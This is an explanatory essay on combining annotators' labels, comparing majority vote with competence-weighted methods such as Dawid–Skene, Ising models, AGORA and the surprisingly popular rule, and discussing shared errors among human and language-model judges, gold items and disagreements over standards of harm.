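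Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, calculate the covariance between every two annotators' votes and find the main pattern in the resulting table, its leading eigenvector. Each annotator's entry in the eigenvector is proportional to 2π − 1, where π is the average of that person's accuracy on the two labels, so the ranking works even when one label is more common. They also use the entries as voting weights, and found that the resulting labels gave EM a better starting point than majority vote did. In Ana's panel, the weights would be in the ratio 0.9 to 0.2, which produces the same labels as log-odds weights.

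With 100 shared pairs, the standard error is about three percentage points for Ana and Ben's agreement rate and five points for the other rates. The 90.5% rate is clearly higher than the rest, but 59% and 52% are hard to tell apart. Rough estimates are enough here. The labels stay the same as long as the two experts get equal weights, each more than one and a half times a novice's. If the estimates wrongly put Ana so far above Ben that her vote always decides when they disagree, the panel's accuracy falls to her own 95%, which still beats majority vote.

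Sparse data is a bigger problem. Bonald and Combes prove limits on how accurately any method can estimate competence, and show that their own method comes close to those limits. If each annotator labels half as large a share of the items, their method needs about four times as many items to estimate competence equally well, because any two annotators then have only a quarter as large a share of the items in common. If everyone's θ halves, it needs about 16 times as many. Large preference datasets are therefore a difficult case, because annotators share few pairs.

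### The mirror-image solution

We can't tell from agreement alone whether Ana and Ben are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Suppose we replace every competence p with 1 − p and reverse every latent label. The experts are now right 5% of the time and the novices 40%, but every agreement rate is the same as before. When the two labels are equally common, the reversed version gives every possible set of votes the same probability as the original, so collecting more votes of the same kind can never show which version is correct.

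The developer has to choose between the two solutions using an assumption that doesn't come from the votes. Bonald and Combes assume that average competence exceeds 50%, while Parisi and colleagues suggest assuming that most annotators are better than chance. These assumptions usually lead to the same choice, but not always. If Ana and Ben worked with eight people who were each right 40% of the time, average competence would be 51%. The first assumption would lead the developer to the correct solution, and the second to its mirror image. With ten such people instead of eight, the average would drop to 49%, and both assumptions would lead to the mirror image, which gets nearly every label wrong.

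For an ordinary mix of preference pairs, we can reasonably assume that annotators do better than chance on average. We can check this with a few gold items, because the two solutions give opposite labels for every pair. In Ana's panel, the correct solution would match about 96% of the gold items and the mirror image about 4%.

### Competence that carries over between items

Weighting also assumes that someone who was right about earlier pairs will be right about the next one. Suppose Ana and Ben are experts in physics, but the next batch of pairs is about law, where they are right only 60% of the time, like the novices. If the developer keeps their old weights, accuracy on the law pairs is 67.1%, slightly below the 68.3% of a majority vote. If Ana and Ben are right about only 40% of the law pairs, accuracy is 47% with the old weights and 54% with a majority vote.

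A single competence estimate for each annotator can also hide expertise. For example, half the pairs might be about physics and half about law. If Cara, Dev and Eli are right about 95% of the law pairs and 60% of the physics pairs, and Ana and Ben are right about 60% of the law pairs and 95% of the physics pairs, then everyone's overall competence is 77.5%. A developer who knew these averages exactly would give everyone the same weight, which is a majority vote. Estimating competence separately for each subject would reveal both groups of experts, but would leave only half as many pairs for each estimate.

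### When majority vote is already optimal

If all annotators are equally competent and the two labels are equally common, every vote deserves the same weight, so no rule makes fewer errors than majority vote. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, worked out how far this result extends when one label is more common. For an odd number of annotators who all have the same error rate on both labels, majority vote is optimal exactly when:

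error rate < share of items with a given label < 1 − error rate

Majority vote is optimal as long as a one-vote lead is stronger evidence than the difference in how common the labels are. With an error rate of 30%, this holds when each label makes up between 30% and 70% of the items. These limits don't depend on the number of annotators, because the closest possible result is always a lead of one vote.

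Preference pairs easily meet this condition if annotators are equally competent, since a developer can randomize which response comes first, but harm labels often don't meet it. Suppose 5% of responses are harmful and three annotators each have an error rate of 20%. A response flagged by exactly two of the three has only a 17% chance of being harmful. The rule with the fewest errors requires all three to flag a response, which lowers the overall error rate from 10.4% under majority vote to 3.2%. But that rule catches only 51% of the harmful responses, compared with 90% for majority vote, so a developer who cares most about catching harm may prefer majority vote.

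Majority vote can also fail when annotators share a bias toward one response. Suppose three annotators all have the confusion matrix described earlier, choosing the first response 90% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is worse. If two choose the first response and one chooses the second, the second is slightly more likely to be better (54%), because these annotators rarely choose it by mistake. Purificato and colleagues give a separate condition for such cases, which this example fails even though the two labels are equally common.

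They also consider two groups of annotators, but only where changing one vote shifts the odds by the same factor in both groups. This excludes Ana's panel, where an expert's vote carries seven times the weight of a novice's.

At the other extreme, a large crowd can outvote its experts. Kawase, Kuroki and Miyauchi (2019), in *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing*, prove a limit on the accuracy of majority vote when most people guess at random. With two experts and 64 guessers choosing between two answers, majority vote is right at most 60% of the time, however good the experts are. Giving the guessers no weight would make the vote as accurate as the experts alone.

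### Rare labels that few annotators recognize

Suppose again that 5% of responses are harmful. Two specialists each flag 90% of the harmful responses, and three other annotators each flag 20%. Each of the five also flags 5% of the harmless responses.

Majority vote catches only 41% of the harmful responses. Adding annotators in the same proportions lowers that share, because the average annotator flags only 48% of them. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* that, in effect, a large crowd's majority vote recovers every label reliably if average competence exceeds 50% on each label separately, so high accuracy on harmless responses can't make up for low accuracy on harmful ones.

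If a developer knew each person's confusion matrix, the best rule would label a response harmful when both specialists flag it, or when one specialist and at least two others do. This rule catches 83% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags only 0.3% of the harmless ones. Overall accuracy rises only from 97.0% to 98.8%, so a test that measures only accuracy would make a large improvement look small.

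If each annotator had only a single competence estimate, the three others would still outvote the two specialists. The specialists label 94.8% of all responses correctly and the others 91.3%, which gives each specialist a weight of 2.89 and each of the others 2.34. Rare labels are therefore a strong reason to estimate competence separately for each label, as the Dawid–Skene model does.

Singer and colleagues add item difficulty in a model called CC-Rasch:

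P(annotator is correct, if the true label is k) = σ(annotator's ability for k − item's difficulty for k)

They compared it with other methods on crowdsourced datasets with known answers. The table gives averages across the 16 datasets with two possible labels. Recall is the share of items with the rarer label that a method labels correctly, and balanced accuracy is the average of that share and the same share for the more common label.

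| Method | Recall of the rarer label | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.2% | 80.9% |
| GLAD | 72.0% | 81.2% |
| Dawid–Skene | 81.1% | 84.4% |
| CC-Rasch | 85.9% | 84.7% |

GLAD, which models item difficulty but gives each annotator a single ability, recovered the rarer label no better than majority vote, while Dawid–Skene did eight points better. Results varied widely between datasets, but on the two with fewer than five labels per item, Dawid–Skene did no better than majority vote (68.1% against 68.6%). Many preference datasets have similarly few labels per pair.

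Higher recall can also bring more false alarms. In one dataset, annotators judged whether two listings describe the same product, which is true of about one pair in eight. CC-Rasch raised recall of the matches from 61% to 83%, but its macro F1, a score that also penalizes false alarms, fell from 0.77 to 0.71. Dawid–Skene raised recall only to 64%, but it raised macro F1 to 0.84.

The study measures how well each method recovers rare labels, not how well it recovers the answers of a correct minority of annotators. These are the same task when only a few annotators recognize the rare label, but most annotators may label an obvious example correctly.

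### Tests on difficult quizzes

Kawase and colleagues tested how well a developer can identify a few experts in a large crowd. They used other researchers' data from six multiple-choice quizzes, each taken by 36 to 111 crowdworkers. The questions required specialist knowledge and had four to six options, and every worker answered every question in their quiz.

Their method, Top-2, first measures how surprising each pair's agreement is, given how often people in the crowd agree on average. It then repeatedly removes the person with the weakest total agreement with those who remain, until two are left. For each question, it accepts these two people's answer if they agree. If they disagree, it adds people back in reverse order of removal until two give the same answer.

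The table shows the number of correct answers, calculated from the published percentages:

| Quiz | Questions | Majority vote | GLAD | Top-2 | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 24 | 15 | 13 | 18 | 19 |
| English | 30 | 14 | 17 | 22 | 21 |
| IT | 25 | 19 | 18 | 20 | 21 |
| Medicine | 36 | 24 | 25 | 34 | 33 |
| Pokémon | 20 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| Science | 20 | 11 | 11 | 18 | 17 |
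| Total | 155 | 96 | 101 | 132 | 131 |

Top-2 answered 85% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for majority vote. It did about as well as the best person on each quiz, without being given that person's identity.

In Kawase and colleagues' results, majority vote was wrong on 59 questions. Top-2 got 36 more questions right than majority vote, so it must have corrected at least 36 of those errors. On each question it corrected, people who knew the answer had lost the vote or tied. Top-2 may also have overturned some correct majorities, but Kawase and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so we can't tell how many.

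GLAD gained little over majority vote. Kawase and colleagues argue that most methods of this kind strengthen the majority's answers, and their simulations are consistent with this. They created crowds of 100 people in which a few experts were right 90% of the time and everyone else guessed among five options:

| Experts among 100 people | Majority vote | GLAD | Top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 35% | 88% |
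| 4 | 42% | 94% | 99% |
| 6 | 55% | 98% | 99% |

GLAD recovered most of the correct answers when there were four or more experts. With only two, it failed on most questions, even though the experts agreed enough for Top-2 to find the correct answers. A rater model can therefore miss a correct minority that another method could find from the same votes.

Experts are easier to identify from quiz answers than from preference judgments. Two people guessing among five options agree 20% of the time, but two people guessing on a preference pair agree 50% of the time, so agreement between experts stands out less on preference pairs. Also, few developers would pay 50 people to judge the same pair.

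### Tests on ordinary crowdsourced datasets

The gains are smaller when most annotators are reasonably good. Purificato and colleagues compared aggregation methods on six datasets with known answers. The table compares majority vote with iterative weighted majority voting, which alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the annotators' weights.

| Dataset | Labels per item | Possible labels | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
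|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 5 | 2 | 88.7% | 90.4% |
| SP_amt | 20 | 2 | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| ZC_in | 5 | 2 | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| D-Product | 3 | 2 | 90.5% | 92.8% |
| CF_amt | 20 | 5 | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| MS | 4 | 10 | 70.7% | 79.9% |

Weighting made no difference on the two datasets with 20 labels per item, probably because that many votes had already averaged out most random errors. On the others it raised accuracy by 1.0 to 9.2 points, with the largest gain where annotators chose among ten labels. These figures measure overall accuracy, so they show only the net effect of correcting wrong majorities and overturning correct ones.

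Some weighted methods beat the researchers' estimate of the theoretical optimum. On SP, the weighted vote exceeded the estimated 89.1%. On D-Product, majority vote matched the estimated 90.5%, but Dawid–Skene reached 94.0%. Purificato and colleagues note that they could only approximate the annotators' error rates. Another likely reason is that they gave all annotators the same confusion matrix, so their optimum left out any benefit from knowing who was more accurate. A developer who uses their condition should first check that the annotators are about equally competent.

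Their results for Dawid–Skene on other datasets look unreliable. They report an accuracy of 50.2% on SP, no better than guessing, and 25.7% on CF_amt. On what appears to be the same CF_amt data, Singer and colleagues found that Dawid–Skene did slightly better than majority vote, with a macro F1 of 0.727 compared with 0.723. The low accuracies are more likely due to a fault in the software or its settings than to a failure of the model.

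### Modeling individual doctors

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, trained a neural network to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a five-point scale. Each of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded only some of the 126,522 retinal photographs in the training data. Two doctors grading the same photograph agreed only 55.4% of the time. For the test, three retina specialists graded 3,547 other photographs and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. The researchers removed these specialists' grades from the training data.

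The standard network learned to predict the average of the doctors' grades for each photograph. The new one learned to predict the grades of 30 doctors separately, with one more output for all the doctors who had graded fewer than 1,000 photographs. It then combined the 31 predictions.

| Training method | Errors on the test photographs |
|---|---|
| Average of the doctors' grades | 23.83% |
| Labels from an EM competence model | 23.74% |
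| Individual doctors, equal weights | 21.86% |
| Individual doctors, learned weights | 20.58% |

The full method classified about 115 more photographs correctly than the standard network, making 14% fewer errors. Most of the gain came from predicting each doctor's grades separately, and the learned weights added 1.28 points. The researchers chose these weights without gold items. For each training photograph, they adjusted the weights so that the predictions for doctors who had not graded it came closer to the grades of those who had.

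The EM model, which changed only the labels, hardly helped, possibly because neural networks already average out many random errors during training. When Guan and colleagues randomly replaced half the labels in a set of handwritten digits with wrong ones, a network trained on that set misread only 2.3% of new digits, compared with 1.0% after training on correct labels.

This is good evidence that a developer should keep track of who gave which label. It is weaker evidence about correct minorities, because the baseline was the doctors' average grade rather than their majority grade, and the researchers report only overall measures of accuracy, without separating out photographs on which most of the original doctors had been wrong.

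### Correct answers that most people did not select

*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to measuring what majority vote discards. Fifteen crowdworkers read each of 975 sentences from medical papers and selected every relationship the sentence expressed between two terms, such as a drug treating a disease. The researchers evaluated the answers for the relationships "treats" and "causes".

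Majority vote found 78.1% of the correct relationships and missed the rest mostly because fewer than half of the workers had selected them. The researchers' method, CrowdTruth, scores each relationship by how many workers selected it compared with the alternatives, and can accept one without a majority. It found 96.2% of the correct relationships, but only 86.0% of its answers were correct, compared with 92.4% for majority vote. The gain shows that minority answers contained useful information, but it doesn't show that a rater model would recover them, because CrowdTruth does not weight votes by competence.

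Failing to select a relationship is also weaker evidence than voting against it, since a worker may have overlooked it. The comparison also favours CrowdTruth because the researchers chose its cut-off to give the best result on the same sentences. Where the crowd and the experts disagreed, one of the researchers decided which answer was correct. When they instead used only the experts' answers as the standard, majority vote did about as well as CrowdTruth on this task.

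## Errors that annotators share, and what is needed to correct them

If annotators err independently, log-odds weights let two experts outvote three novices, and 96.4% of the labels are correct. But annotators often make the same mistake on the same pair because they share a misconception, take the same shortcut or, if they are language models, learned from similar text. Their agreement on the wrong label then looks like competence.

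### Three novices who always agree

Suppose Ana and Ben are still right on 95% of pairs and err independently. Cara, Dev and Eli are still right on 60%, but they now always agree with each other. They hold three of the five votes, so majority vote always picks their answer and is right only 60% of the time.

A rater model that assumes annotators err independently does no better. Under that assumption, the novices can agree on every pair only if they are always right or always wrong, so the model takes their common answer as the latent label and gives each novice a competence of 100%. Ana matches that answer when she and the novices are all right or all wrong, which happens on 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 59% of pairs, so the model estimates her competence, and Ben's, at 59%. It assigns a probability near 1 to every label, even though 40% of the labels are wrong.

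More data of the same kind only strengthens the error. As long as the model assumes that annotators err independently, each new pair multiplies the odds favouring these wrong estimates over the true competences by about 2.6 on average, so after ten pairs the odds are about 17,000 to 1.

The problem comes from estimating competence from agreement. If a developer knew the true competences, the usual weights would still work well, because Ana and Ben together would outweigh the novices, and 96.0% of the labels would be right. The only error would be in the confidence assigned to some labels. When Ana and Ben disagree, the novices decide the label, and the formula gives it a 77% chance of being correct when the true figure is 60%.

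A developer can detect shared errors with the formula that Bonald and Combes use to estimate competence from the agreement rates of three annotators. Ana's estimated competence is 95% when she is grouped with Ben and Cara, but 59% when she is grouped with Cara and Dev. If errors were independent, every group would give the same estimate, so the mismatch shows that some annotators share errors.

### Length, fluency and common training

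The novices could behave this way without knowing each other. If the longer response is the better one in 60% of pairs, each novice could be choosing the longer response every time. The model would then treat length as quality and give Ana and Ben lower competence estimates because they judged the content. A shared habit of choosing the more fluent response, or the one that flatters the user, would have the same effect.

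Some models, such as the one by Bugakova and colleagues, estimate how strongly each annotator responds to an irrelevant feature. The developer must first decide that the feature is irrelevant, which is hard for a feature like length when better responses also tend to be longer, as in *JudgmentBench*.

Shared errors are more of a concern with model judges. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, list training data, architectures and prompts among the things these judges share. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, call it "correlation collapse" when a panel looks confident only because its members share a bias.

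*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) combined the votes of 38 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs with objectively correct answers, using log-odds weights learned from gold items. The formula assigned at least 90% confidence to its answers on 87% of the pairs, but only 77.7% of those answers were correct. Shared errors are the likely explanation, because the formula counts each repetition of a mistake as independent evidence.

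### Modeling the dependence

Balasubramanian and colleagues replace the independence assumption with an Ising model, which physicists first used to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet align. Each judge votes 1 or 0, for example for "relevant" or "not relevant". For each correct label, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to:

exp(total of h for the judges who vote 1 + total of W for every two judges who both vote 1)

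Each judge has a value h, which reflects how readily that judge votes 1. Each pair of judges has a coupling W, which is positive if they vote 1 together more often than their separate tendencies would produce and negative if they do so less often.

If the couplings are the same whichever label is correct, they cancel when we compare the two labels, and the best rule is still a weighted vote. But the weights change, because the novices' couplings, rather than their competence, can now explain their agreement. If the couplings differ between the labels, the best rule also adds or subtracts an amount for each pair of judges who both vote 1, so the pattern of agreement is also evidence about which label is correct.

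In one example with three judges, assuming that they vote independently gives label 1 a 97% chance of being correct on an item when the true chance is 4%. Judges 1 and 3 usually vote together and judge 2 usually votes against them, but on this item judges 2 and 3 vote 1 and judge 1 votes 0. That combination is rare under either label, but 25 times rarer when the correct label is 1 than when it is 0. The independence formula uses the exact rate at which each judge votes 1 under each label, but ignores which combinations of votes are rare.

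The example is extreme because this set of votes would occur on only one item in 400, and two of the three judges are wrong far more often than right. Over all possible votes, the published probabilities imply an error rate of 16.2% if we assume independence and 13.8% if we use the true model.

Adding judges does not necessarily correct the errors they share. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this with a case in which every judge is better than chance, but whenever the correct label is 1, the judges lean heavily the same way, usually towards 1 and sometimes towards 0. If half the items have the label 1 and the judges lean towards 0 on a fifth of those, a rule that assumes the judges are independent has an error rate of about 10%, however many judges are added. With a large panel, a rule that assigns label 1 whenever the vote is lopsided in either direction makes almost no errors.

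The researchers tested their models with six language models as judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. They used EM, without gold labels, to fit every model except the plain majority vote. The table shows how often each method matched the reference labels.

| Method | Relevance of a passage | Toxicity of a comment | Correctness of a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
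| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising model, same couplings for both labels | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, separate couplings | 90% | 79% | 68% |

These large gains suggest that shared errors among model judges reduce accuracy more than differences in competence do. However, the toxicity result measures agreement with a human majority, because the reference labels counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its human annotators had marked it so. The summaries are a better test of correctness, because someone had deliberately inserted errors into the incorrect ones.

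The method suits a small panel that judges every item. With six judges, the version with separate couplings has 21 numbers to estimate for each label, compared with six under independence. With 100 annotators there would be 4,950 couplings for each label, and most pairs of annotators would have judged few items in common.

### AGORA, an alternative to Dawid–Skene for ratings

Data can run short even with a few judges if they give ratings instead of votes. On a five-point scale, the Dawid–Skene model estimates 20 free numbers per judge. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, reduces this to five by using the order of the scale:

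P(rating is k or higher) = σ(reliability × quality − threshold for k)

AGORA gives each judge one reliability and four thresholds. The thresholds describe the judge's severity and use of the scale, much as in the Rasch model. The reliability describes how closely the judge's ratings follow quality, and doubling it roughly quadruples the judge's weight. If judges rate several qualities, such as coherence and relevance, AGORA estimates separate values for each and how strongly the qualities correlate, so that ratings of one can inform the estimate of another.

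Ahn proves that, on scales with three to ten points, Dawid–Skene needs more items than AGORA to reach the same accuracy, even when the assumptions of both models hold. To test AGORA, Ahn drew 100 random panels of five language models and compared their combined scores with human ratings of summaries (SummEval), chat responses (Topical-Chat) and translations (WMT22). The table shows the average rank correlation for 50 items and for the full dataset.

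| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | WMT22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.518 / 0.543 | 0.715 / 0.703 | 0.441 / 0.434 |
| Average without the judge who agrees least | 0.538 / 0.562 | 0.719 / 0.710 | 0.452 / 0.437 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 / 0.561 | 0.702 / 0.717 | 0.420 / 0.438 |
| AGORA | 0.545 / 0.568 | 0.728 / 0.729 | 0.450 / 0.439 |

This is one of the few direct comparisons between a rater model and a consensus filter. AGORA beat the filter, which drops one judge from each panel, in five of six comparisons, but by at most 0.019. With 50 items, the filter beat Dawid–Skene on all three datasets. Most of AGORA's advantage over the plain average came from the reliabilities. A version with thresholds but equal reliabilities scored 0.527 on the small SummEval samples and did no better than the plain average on Topical-Chat.

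AGORA doesn't correct shared errors, because it assumes that judges rate independently once we know an item's quality. If three judges always gave identical ratings, it would treat them as highly reliable. Ahn checked panels that contained two models from the same family, and AGORA still beat the plain average in 96% of them. But shared errors distort the plain average too, so this comparison can't show how much they distorted AGORA's estimates. Ahn acknowledges that AGORA inherits any bias that all the judges share.

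### Two explanations for the same votes

An Ising model can represent the fact that Cara, Dev and Eli err together. It can also represent a world in which they are always right, and Ana and Ben are the ones who err together:

| | Novices share errors | Ana and Ben share errors |
|---|---|---|
| Competence of Ana and Ben | 95% | 59% |
| Competence of Cara, Dev and Eli | 60% | 100% |
| Ana and Ben both side with the other three | 54.25% of pairs | 54.25% of pairs |
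| Ana and Ben both oppose the other three | 36.25% of pairs | 36.25% of pairs |
| Ana and Ben disagree with each other | 9.5% of pairs | 9.5% of pairs |

The two explanations predict the same votes, so no amount of voting data can separate them. Assuming that annotators are better than chance rules out a mirror-image solution when errors are independent, but it doesn't help here because everyone is better than chance in both columns. A preference for simpler models would favor the wrong explanation, which needs only one coupling, between Ana and Ben, while the correct one has to link all three novices.

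The explanations imply different labels. Ana and Ben both oppose the novices on 36.25% of pairs. On those pairs, Ana and Ben are right 99.6% of the time under the correct explanation and never under the wrong one. The Ising models in the experiment produced labels that were more often right, but the votes alone could not have guaranteed that. A developer needs information from outside the votes to know which group to believe.

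### Gold items

A gold item gives that information directly. A single gold pair on which Ana and Ben oppose the novices would almost settle the matter, and ten gold pairs chosen at random have a 99% chance of including at least one such pair. A developer could also use the votes to find pairs on which the two groups disagree, and pay a specialist to check only those.

The gold items have to resemble the rest of the data. If the novices always choose the longer response, they will get a gold pair right only when the correct response is longer. A test that pairs worked solutions with short wrong answers would therefore give them a perfect score. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs with longer and shorter correct responses would reveal the habit. It would also show that the novices' votes add nothing, since a developer can measure length without them.

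Gold items also can't correct every label. If all five annotators make the same mistake on a misleading question, their votes are unanimous and no set of positive weights will change the result. Gold items can show how common such questions are, but they identify the other affected pairs only if those pairs share a visible feature.

#### Calibration, and whether to keep weak judges

Li also used gold items to calibrate a panel's confidence. If the formula assigns 77% confidence to a group of labels, but 60% of such labels are right on the gold items, calibration replaces 77% with 60%. This corrects the overconfidence that shared errors cause, even if nobody knows which judges share them.

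Li mainly asked whether to keep all the judges or only the most accurate. In theory, a developer who knows exactly how votes relate to correct labels never does worse with more votes, because they can weight the votes to ignore a useless judge and reverse one who is usually wrong.

Li tested this on four benchmarks with known answers. In each of 100 trials, Li used half the pairs as gold items to choose judges, set weights and calibrate, and the other half as the test. Li measured log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the correct label). Giving the correct label a probability of 50% every time scores 0.693, and giving it 99% scores 0.010.

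| Benchmark | Pairs | Judges | Log loss with all judges | Log loss with the best five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 53 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

Without calibration, keeping only the best five judges raised accuracy from 73.9% to 79.3% on JudgeBench and from 93.6% to 95.9% on RewardBench. After calibration, keeping all the judges gave a lower loss on every benchmark than removing the weak ones.

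The calibrated results look implausibly good, though. On JudgeBench, a plain majority vote was right 70.4% of the time before calibration and 100% after it. Calibration adjusts confidence, and by Li's measure it barely changed the order of the scores, so it should not be able to correct the roughly 30% of labels that were wrong.

Li's most flexible calibration methods scored a log loss of 0.001 on all four benchmarks. Li attributes those scores to memorization of the gold items, but memorization would not normally help on new pairs. Another possible explanation is that the data always coded the correct response as 1, so calibration could learn to predict 1 every time, regardless of the judgments. Always giving 1 a probability of 99.9% would produce the same log loss.

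If the coding is the cause, the log losses are little evidence of the value of weak judges. The accuracy figures from before calibration are not affected by this problem, and they favour pruning. But that pruning relied on gold items, so this result does not support removing judges because they disagree with the majority.

### Independently verified expertise

A developer may instead know something about the annotators, such as a qualification or a test result. Suppose Ana answers 19 of 20 test questions correctly. That result is about 1,000 times as likely if her competence is 95% as if it is 59%, so it strongly favours the correct explanation of the panel's votes.

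The evidence is only this strong if the test measures the same skill as the task. Experts who learned from the same textbooks may also share errors, so a qualification can justify giving them more weight but not assuming that they err independently. The same caution applies to a model judge with a high benchmark score, particularly if its training data included the benchmark.

### Repeated and reworded items

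A cheaper check is to ask annotators the same question twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that a developer needs 15 to 20 repeats per person to measure consistency reliably. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

Rewording an item tests whether an annotator responds to its meaning or its wording. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harm of prompts from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing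 automatic shutdown.

Checking whether annotators repeat their own answers can detect random answering, but it can't detect a stable error, such as the belief that Mercury has the shortest day. In Ana's panel, the check could even make a novice look more reliable than Ana. If her errors are random slips, she will repeat her own answer on 90.5% of pairs, while a novice who always chooses the longer response will do so on 100%.

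#### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested the effect of removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms. To identify these annotators without repeated items, they grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with random selections of that person's ratings. They then compared majority labels, counting a rating above 50 as "harmful".

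Filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points, not the 13.2 that the paper's abstract presents as the effect of filtering.

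The study does not show that the new labels were more correct, because nobody compared them with known answers. Many judgments of harm have no known answer. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model.

The measure of consistency is also doubtful, because prompts within a theme can differ greatly in harm. Someone who carefully separates mild privacy questions from dangerous ones will look less consistent than someone who gives every privacy prompt a 40 and every self-harm prompt a 90. The filter may therefore favour people who judge by topic. The study does show that the choice of annotators can change many labels, and that this filter systematically removed the more lenient annotators.

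#### Testing a panel of model judges

Repeating and rewording questions is easier when the judges are language models. Ba and colleagues showed panels of five to 17 such judges the same pair of answers in a different order or, in some cases, with stricter instructions. They combined three warning signs into a risk score for each item: an uncertain panel, judges whose confidence differs from the level predicted from the rest of the panel, and verdicts that change with the order or instructions.

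The score needs no gold labels. In the half of the items with the lowest risk scores, the panel's majority was wrong on 14.7% of items, averaged over five benchmarks. When the best of the simpler measures was used to select the half, the majority was wrong on 17.4%. On every benchmark, the score also separated right from wrong verdicts better than the other measures did among items where at least 80% of the judges agreed. On one item, all the judges chose the wrong answer, but their verdicts were so sensitive to the order of the answers that it received a risk score of 0.97 out of 1.

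This shows that a developer can detect some shared errors without knowing the correct label. But two of the benchmarks had no reordered or reworded items, so the improvement there came only from the other two warning signs. Swapping the order of two answers also doesn't change which one is longer, so that test would not detect a shared preference for longer answers. Ba and colleagues intend the score to help decide which items people should review, and warn that a low score does not guarantee a correct verdict.

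### Predictions of other people's votes

Annotators can also supply outside information about a single question. Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed the "surprisingly popular" rule in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The rule selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if it loses the vote.

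In the earlier question about the shortest day, 60% of people choose Mercury and 40% choose Jupiter, which is correct. Suppose people know roughly that 90% would choose Mercury if it were correct, and 60% would if Jupiter were correct. Mercury wins the vote in both cases, so the majority can't show which answer is correct. But nobody is sure which case they are in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% of people will choose Mercury.

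If both situations seem equally likely at first, someone who favours Mercury gives it a 60% chance of being correct and predicts that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people will choose it. Someone who favours Jupiter gives Mercury a 20% chance and predicts 66%. With three people for Mercury and two for Jupiter, the average prediction is 73.2% for Mercury and 26.8% for Jupiter. Jupiter gets 40% of the votes, more than people predicted, so the rule selects Jupiter.

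The rule picks the correct minority answer here because the people who chose it know that it is unpopular. If the two people who chose Jupiter thought their answer was obvious and predicted only 10% for Mercury, the average prediction for Mercury would drop to 50.8%. Mercury's actual share of 60% would then exceed the prediction, and the rule would wrongly choose Mercury.

It can also overturn a correct majority. Suppose four people choose the right answer and expect 90% of others to agree, while one person holds a fringe belief and expects 80% to reject it. The average prediction for the fringe answer is 12%, but it gets 20% of the votes, so it wins. An unpopular belief can win this way, whether or not it is true, when the people who hold it know it is unpopular.

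Small panels make the rule unreliable even when people predict sensibly. In the Jupiter example, with a random panel of five, the rule would find the correct answer 66% of the time, compared with 32% for majority vote. With 50 people, the rule would be correct 99% of the time. Few preference pairs get 50 annotators, and every prediction takes extra time.

Shared habits can also defeat the rule. If everyone chooses the longer response and expects others to do the same, no answer is surprisingly popular. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe a related method for panels of language models that replaces predictions with statistics on how one judge votes given another's vote. They object that these statistics take a lot of data to estimate and that the method assumes judges err independently, so it is weakest where errors are shared.

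## Disagreements of value and the limits of competence scores

Gold items can show which annotators to believe when a question has a correct answer. Many questions about harm, tone and taste have no correct answer, but a rater model still assigns each item one latent label and scores every annotator against it. An annotator who consistently applies an unpopular standard therefore gets a low competence estimate, just like one who makes mistakes.

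### Two standards of harm

Suppose ten annotators mark responses as harmful or not harmful, and the instructions don't define harm. Seven use an injury standard, which counts a response as harmful if it could help someone hurt people. Three use a dignity standard, which counts a response as harmful if it demeans a group of people. Each annotator applies their own standard correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent.

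| Type of response | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Harmless by both standards | 40% |
| Harmful by both standards | 20% |
| Harmful only by the injury standard | 20% |
| Harmful only by the dignity standard | 20% |

Both groups flag the same share of responses, so severity, a stable offset, can't explain why they disagree.

A Dawid–Skene model with two labels can represent only one standard. The votes are most probable if the latent label follows the injury standard, because that accounts for the votes of seven people instead of three. The seven therefore get a competence of 95%. An annotator who uses the dignity standard matches the latent label on 95% of the responses where the standards agree and 5% of the others, for a competence of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59%. A dignity vote has a log-odds weight of 0.36 and an injury vote has a weight of 2.94, so it takes about eight dignity votes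 to balance one injury vote.

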